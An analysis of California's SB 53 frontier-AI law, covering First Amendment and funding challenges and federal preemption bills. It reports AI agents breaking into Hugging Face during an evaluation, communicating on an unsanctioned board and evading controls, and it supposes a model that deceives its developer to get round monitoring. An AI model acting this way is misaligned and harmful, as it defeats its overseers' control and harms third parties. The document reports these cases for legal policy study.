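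SB 53 also requires large developers to publish opinions about risk in their frameworks and assessment summaries. A company that thinks these risks are imaginary could object to discussing them on the state's terms. It could argue that the subject is controversial by citing the leaked draft of the order, which dismissed SB 53's premise as speculation.

California would have good counterarguments. SB 53 deals with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over models, and does not require companies to disclose which lawful opinions or images they allow. Developers choose their own thresholds and wording, and they may redact trade secrets and sensitive security information. Much of the required content, such as a model's release date and supported languages, is plainly factual. The required incident reports also resemble those that governments have long demanded from other dangerous industries.

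The next major ruling on these questions will probably come from xAI's challenge to another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, arguing that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague.

Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI a preliminary injunction in early March 2026. He thought the company had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but an injunction requires a likelihood. He faulted xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). However, a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, shows that he leaned towards intermediate scrutiny,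 which is harder for California to meet than the *Zauderer* test. He reasoned that the Supreme Court has seldom used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In July California argued that the disclosures help customers choose between products and are "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reported. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a supporting brief from the institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University that might have been expected to distrust compelled speech. It argued that a few large companies control what the public knows about AI systems and that transparency laws can loosen this control. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which also supports the law, expected a decision before the end of 2026 in CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency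 (AB 2013)* (2026), but none appears to have come out by early December.

A ruling against AB 2013 would not suspend SB 53, so Transformer's headline, *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, goes too far, though it captures what California's supporters fear. Such a ruling could still give a developer a strong argument against SB 53's public disclosures, especially if the court applied strict scrutiny. A ruling for California would help SB 53 less than it might seem, because AB 2013's list of data sources is more clearly factual than SB 53's assessment of catastrophic risk.

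Compelled speech is the stronger of the two grounds. The Supreme Court rejected the broadest version of the Commerce Clause argument in *Ross*, while the Ninth Circuit has twice ruled against California's reporting laws on First Amendment grounds. But a successful First Amendment challenge might strike down only part of SB 53. Courts usually remove only the invalid parts of a statute if the rest can work without them, so the whistleblower protections and incident reports could survive even if the published frameworks did not.

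The Task Force would probably also need a company to sue first. The free-speech rights at issue belong to developers, so the federal government would have trouble suing over them on its own. Some developers have little reason to sue. Anthropic, one of the largest, endorsed SB 53 before it passed. xAI is the obvious candidate, given its record.

### Could California lose federal money?

Section 5(a) of the order concerns BEAD, the $42.45 billion broadband programme that Congress created in 2021. It would withhold only non-deployment funds, the money left after states have paid to build networks. These funds total about $21 billion nationally. California could lose only part of its BEAD allocation of about $1.86 billion, because that figure includes construction money that section 5(a) does not affect.

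Commerce can exclude a state under section 5(a) only after naming the state's law in the evaluation that was due in March. Neither that evaluation nor a BEAD notice naming SB 53 appears to have come out by early December. SB 53 would be a natural candidate for inclusion in the evaluation because it is a disclosure law.

If Commerce tried to withhold the money, California could challenge the decision under *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). Congress had told states to set their drinking age at 21 or lose 5 per cent of certain highway funds, and the Supreme Court upheld the condition by seven votes to two. The Court said that a funding condition must serve the general welfare, be clear to the states, relate to the purpose of the programme and not require anything unconstitutional. The financial pressure must also not amount to compulsion.

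California would have trouble proving compulsion. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court found that Congress had unconstitutionally coerced states by threatening to withhold all their Medicaid money, which was more than 10 per cent of an average state's budget. California's whole BEAD allocation is about 0.6 per cent of its $321 billion budget for 2025–26.

The state's arguments about clarity and purpose are better. Congress said nothing about AI laws when it created BEAD, and California had no warning of such a condition when it joined. The connection between broadband and safety reports from AI developers is also weak. Apparently to address this objection, the order tells Commerce to explain how differing state AI rules threaten BEAD-funded networks and the AI applications that need fast connections. But it would be hard to argue that SB 53, which applies to a handful of AI companies,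 hinders laying cable in rural California.

A more basic problem is that Congress set the condition in *Dole*. In *City and County of San Francisco v. Trump* (2018), the Ninth Circuit reviewed an earlier Trump order that denied federal grants to "sanctuary" cities and counties, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. The court ruled 2–1 that the administration needed Congress's permission to withhold appropriated money in pursuit of its own policy. The earlier order told officials to act consistently with the law, but the court held that this wording did not make it lawful.

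That precedent binds federal trial courts in California. The administration would try to distinguish it by pointing to the BEAD statute, which lets a Commerce official approve additional uses of leftover money. But that power over how states spend a grant doesn't obviously extend to deciding which unrelated laws they may keep. The administration might have more success with a procedural argument. In *Department of Education v. California* (2025), the Supreme Court indicated that some disputes over cancelled grants belong in a specialized court for money claims against the government, and this could slow California down.

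Section 5(b) could affect more money, because it covers discretionary grants from every federal agency. It tells agencies to determine whether they may condition these grants on a state not enacting a conflicting AI law or, if the state already has one, on its signing a binding agreement not to enforce that law while the grant lasts. California probably couldn't sue until an agency imposed such a condition. The agency would need authority for the condition in the statute authorizing that grant, and some statutes leave agencies more discretion than BEAD's does.

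If California accepted such an agreement, its attorney general would stop seeking penalties under SB 53 during the grant period, which could make the law much less effective. The agreement would not repeal SB 53, however, and workers who were not parties to it could still sue their employers for retaliation under the whistleblower provisions. When the grant period ended, the attorney general could resume enforcing the rest of the law.

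## Is SB 53 in force today, and could Congress displace it?

SB 53 is in force, and frontier developers have had to comply with it since 1 January 2026. Congress could displace it with a statute but had not done so by early December 2026. The leading bill, as introduced in July, would have stopped California from enforcing most of the law. One of the bill's two main sponsors has since proposed letting stronger state laws stand.

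### The law in operation

In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a framework for complying with it. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, described California as still beginning to implement the law (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). The report discussed choices such as how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort through information about incidents.

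The public can't yet see how many incidents companies have reported. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to start publishing anonymized summaries until 2027.

As far as is known, California's attorney general has not sought a penalty under SB 53. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied the accusation.

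The order changed little. Suppose that on 11 March 2026 a large frontier developer discovered that one of its frontier models, in ordinary use, had deceived the company to get around its monitoring, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The company would have to report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, by 26 March. If the incident also posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company would have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. If it failed to report, the attorney general could sue for up to $1 million per violation.

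The order's deadline for the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws fell on the same day. Even if Commerce had published the list on time and included SB 53, the company would still have owed the same report to the same office and faced the same possible penalty.

### What the law does not reach

SB 53 can be fully in force and still not cover an incident that looks like an obvious case for it. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. State officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported. The act's definition of a critical safety incident supports them. It has four parts:

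- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage
- loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

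The break-in is not known to have injured anyone or caused damage on that scale, so only the part on deception could plausibly apply. The evaluation organization METR found in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents appear to have evaded controls, but that would count only if they had also deceived OpenAI and materially increased catastrophic risk. SB 53 also excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and it is debatable whether a test of hacking skill fits that description.

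Senator Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed his broader bill, SB 1047. OpenAI asked in August for SB 53 to be strengthened. No known amendment followed, and in November the Carnegie report still listed sufficient reporting of serious incidents as something California needed to secure.

California sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November, but for unfair competition and public nuisance. Both claims rest on older, more general laws and don't need SB 53. California's unfair competition law does allow claims based on breaches of other statutes, so the state could still use SB 53 to support that claim. The suit is therefore poor evidence that California is enforcing SB 53, and an injunction against SB 53 would not by itself end the suit.

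SB 53's computing threshold may exclude more than its definition of an incident does. Anthropic disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in December 2026, that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. If Anthropic counted operations the way the statute does, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, those models are not "frontier models" under SB 53. In that case, the company does not have to publish transparency reports for them, and the law encourages but does not require it to report incidents that involve them.

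Anthropic would not escape the law altogether. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, even one model above the threshold, and "most" does not rule one out. The whistleblower protections also cover dangers from any general-purpose model that a frontier developer builds, however little computation it used. But SB 53 is meant to cover the most advanced models, and training methods are improving fast enough that a fixed computation threshold may no longer identify them. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

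### SB 53's clauses on federal law

Under Section 5(e), SB 53 does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". This provision adds little, because valid federal law would prevail under the Supremacy Clause anyway.

Under section 5(d), SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract" between a federal body and a frontier developer. A defence contract that required secrecy about a model might excuse the developer from publishing certain details about it. This is the closest SB 53 comes to letting the executive branch set it aside, but the exemption would apply only to the extent of the conflict and would not help other developers.

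SB 53 also lets developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of California's, if the Office of Emergency Services has designated a federal standard that is "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. A developer that chooses this option complies with California's reporting rules by meeting the federal standard, even if it reports only to the federal government, and violates SB 53 if it fails to meet that standard. The state must withdraw the designation if the standard no longer qualifies. No designation is known so far, and the option does not cover safety frameworks or whistleblower protections.

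### Attempts in Congress before the summer of 2026

In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress may not simply order states not to legislate, even under its power over interstate commerce. To preempt state law, a federal statute must regulate private parties, either by imposing duties on them or by giving them a right to be free of state rules. A law that sets federal duties for AI developers would meet this test more easily than a bare ban on state AI laws.

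Supporters of the ten-year moratorium had put it in a budget bill, but senators rejected it 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025. Republican leaders tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill. IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* reported that two Republican governors, Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, opposed the new attempt. Congressional leaders left preemption out of the defence bill in early December, days before Trump signed the order.

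In section 8 of the order, Trump asked two advisers to recommend legislation preempting state AI laws. Section 8(b) bars them from proposing to preempt state laws on child safety, most aspects of data-centre infrastructure, or a state's own purchase and use of AI. SB 53 falls under none of these exemptions, so the advisers were free to propose preempting it. The exemptions limit only the recommendation, so they do not bind Congress and did not stop the Justice Department from opposing Minnesota's "nudification" law.

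In recommendations published on 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" while leaving the states some authority, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The recommendations have no legal force, and whether SB 53 is an undue burden would depend on the statute Congress wrote.

### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

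Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June. It would have preempted certain state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Its rules for frontier models closely resembled SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

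The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* said the draft would not displace those laws, but DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it could, because the laws impose obligations on developers. DLA Piper's reading is more convincing, since the draft targeted state laws on model development. LawAI opposed the draft as written but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

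On 23 July 2026, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925). Section 9(b) would forbid states to "adopt or enforce" any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own use of AI. Section 9 has no three-year limit.

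California could argue that SB 53's obligations are not "new" because they would predate the federal act, but the argument would probably fail. The clause bans enforcing laws as well as adopting them, which suggests that it covers existing laws, and "new" can also mean additional to the federal duties. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53 first among the laws at which the clause "is aimed", which leaves little doubt about the sponsors' intention. Some judges give little weight to such summaries, however, and clearer wording would avoid a lawsuit.

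On 19 November Trahan released a new outline of the bill, which replaces this ban with floor preemption. Under floor preemption, federal law sets a minimum standard and overrides only weaker state laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the full text had not come out by 29 November, so the last column of this table is provisional.

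| Part of SB 53 | Section 9(b), as introduced | Floor preemption |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks and transparency reports | Probably unenforceable | Survive where they protect the public more than federal rules do |
| Incident reports to California | Probably unenforceable | Probably give way unless California broadens them |
| Whistleblower protections | Probably survive, because they fall outside the three areas | Probably survive |

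Floor preemption might not save SB 53 in its present form, because the FRONTIER Act is stricter in several ways. It would require large frontier developers to undergo an annual independent audit, a requirement California's legislators dropped from SB 53. Developers that breached its transparency, auditing or verification duties could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, and state attorneys general could choose to help enforce those duties. The bill's definition of a critical safety incident includes any loss of control of a frontier model, even if no one is hurt, so the Hugging Face break-in might well have qualified. If a court compared the two laws provision by provision, California's incident rules would look weaker, but the state could amend them to match or exceed the federal standard.

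The July text would take that option away. The bill uses the same 10^26 threshold as SB 53 and allows a federal official to raise it but not lower it. But its ban on state rules covers developers of AI models of any size, so California could not require risk disclosures for powerful models below the federal threshold. Large developers would also have at least a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks, while the ban on state enforcement has no delayed start. As a result, there might be a period of up to a year when neither government could require a framework.

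### One national standard or several?

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want uniform rules instead of a "patchwork of state regulations", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. Developers usually release a model across the country at once, so each new state law can add another set of definitions, deadlines and reports for the same product. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in the states in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimated that preemption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster AI adoption would raise tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast noted that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions.

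These numbers are a weak argument against SB 53, because most of the bills had nothing to do with frontier models and the three states that regulate those models have passed similar laws. A better argument is that the federal government can do things that a state would struggle to do alone. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a model anywhere in the country if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. But Congress could give the Secretary that power without preventing states from requiring safety reports.

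Defenders of state laws reply that a national standard can end up limiting protection. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, complained that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". DeSantis and Sanders had stressed the states' role in protecting consumers while there are no federal rules. The Carnegie report adds that California's experience can supply evidence for federal policy. That is a good reason not to end state experiments permanently when SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and has already revealed gaps.

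Floor preemption answers the complaint about a ceiling, but it gives companies less of the uniformity they want, because all fifty states could still add their own stricter rules. Broadband Breakfast also asked who decides whether a state law is "more protective," and nobody has yet answered. A state might require faster reports than federal law does, but about fewer kinds of incident. Unless Congress writes a clear test or gives the decision to an agency, the courts will have to settle such cases.

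### The bill's prospects

The House referred H.R. 9925 to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Neither chamber is known to have passed the FRONTIER Act since.

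The bill will expire if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control the new House, which improves the chances of a version that spares stronger state laws. But the Senate would also have to pass it, and Trump, who has asked for a single "minimally burdensome" standard, could veto it. Jung (2026) argued in June, in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, that preemption would need support from both parties, and the election has made it harder to pass a bill without that support.
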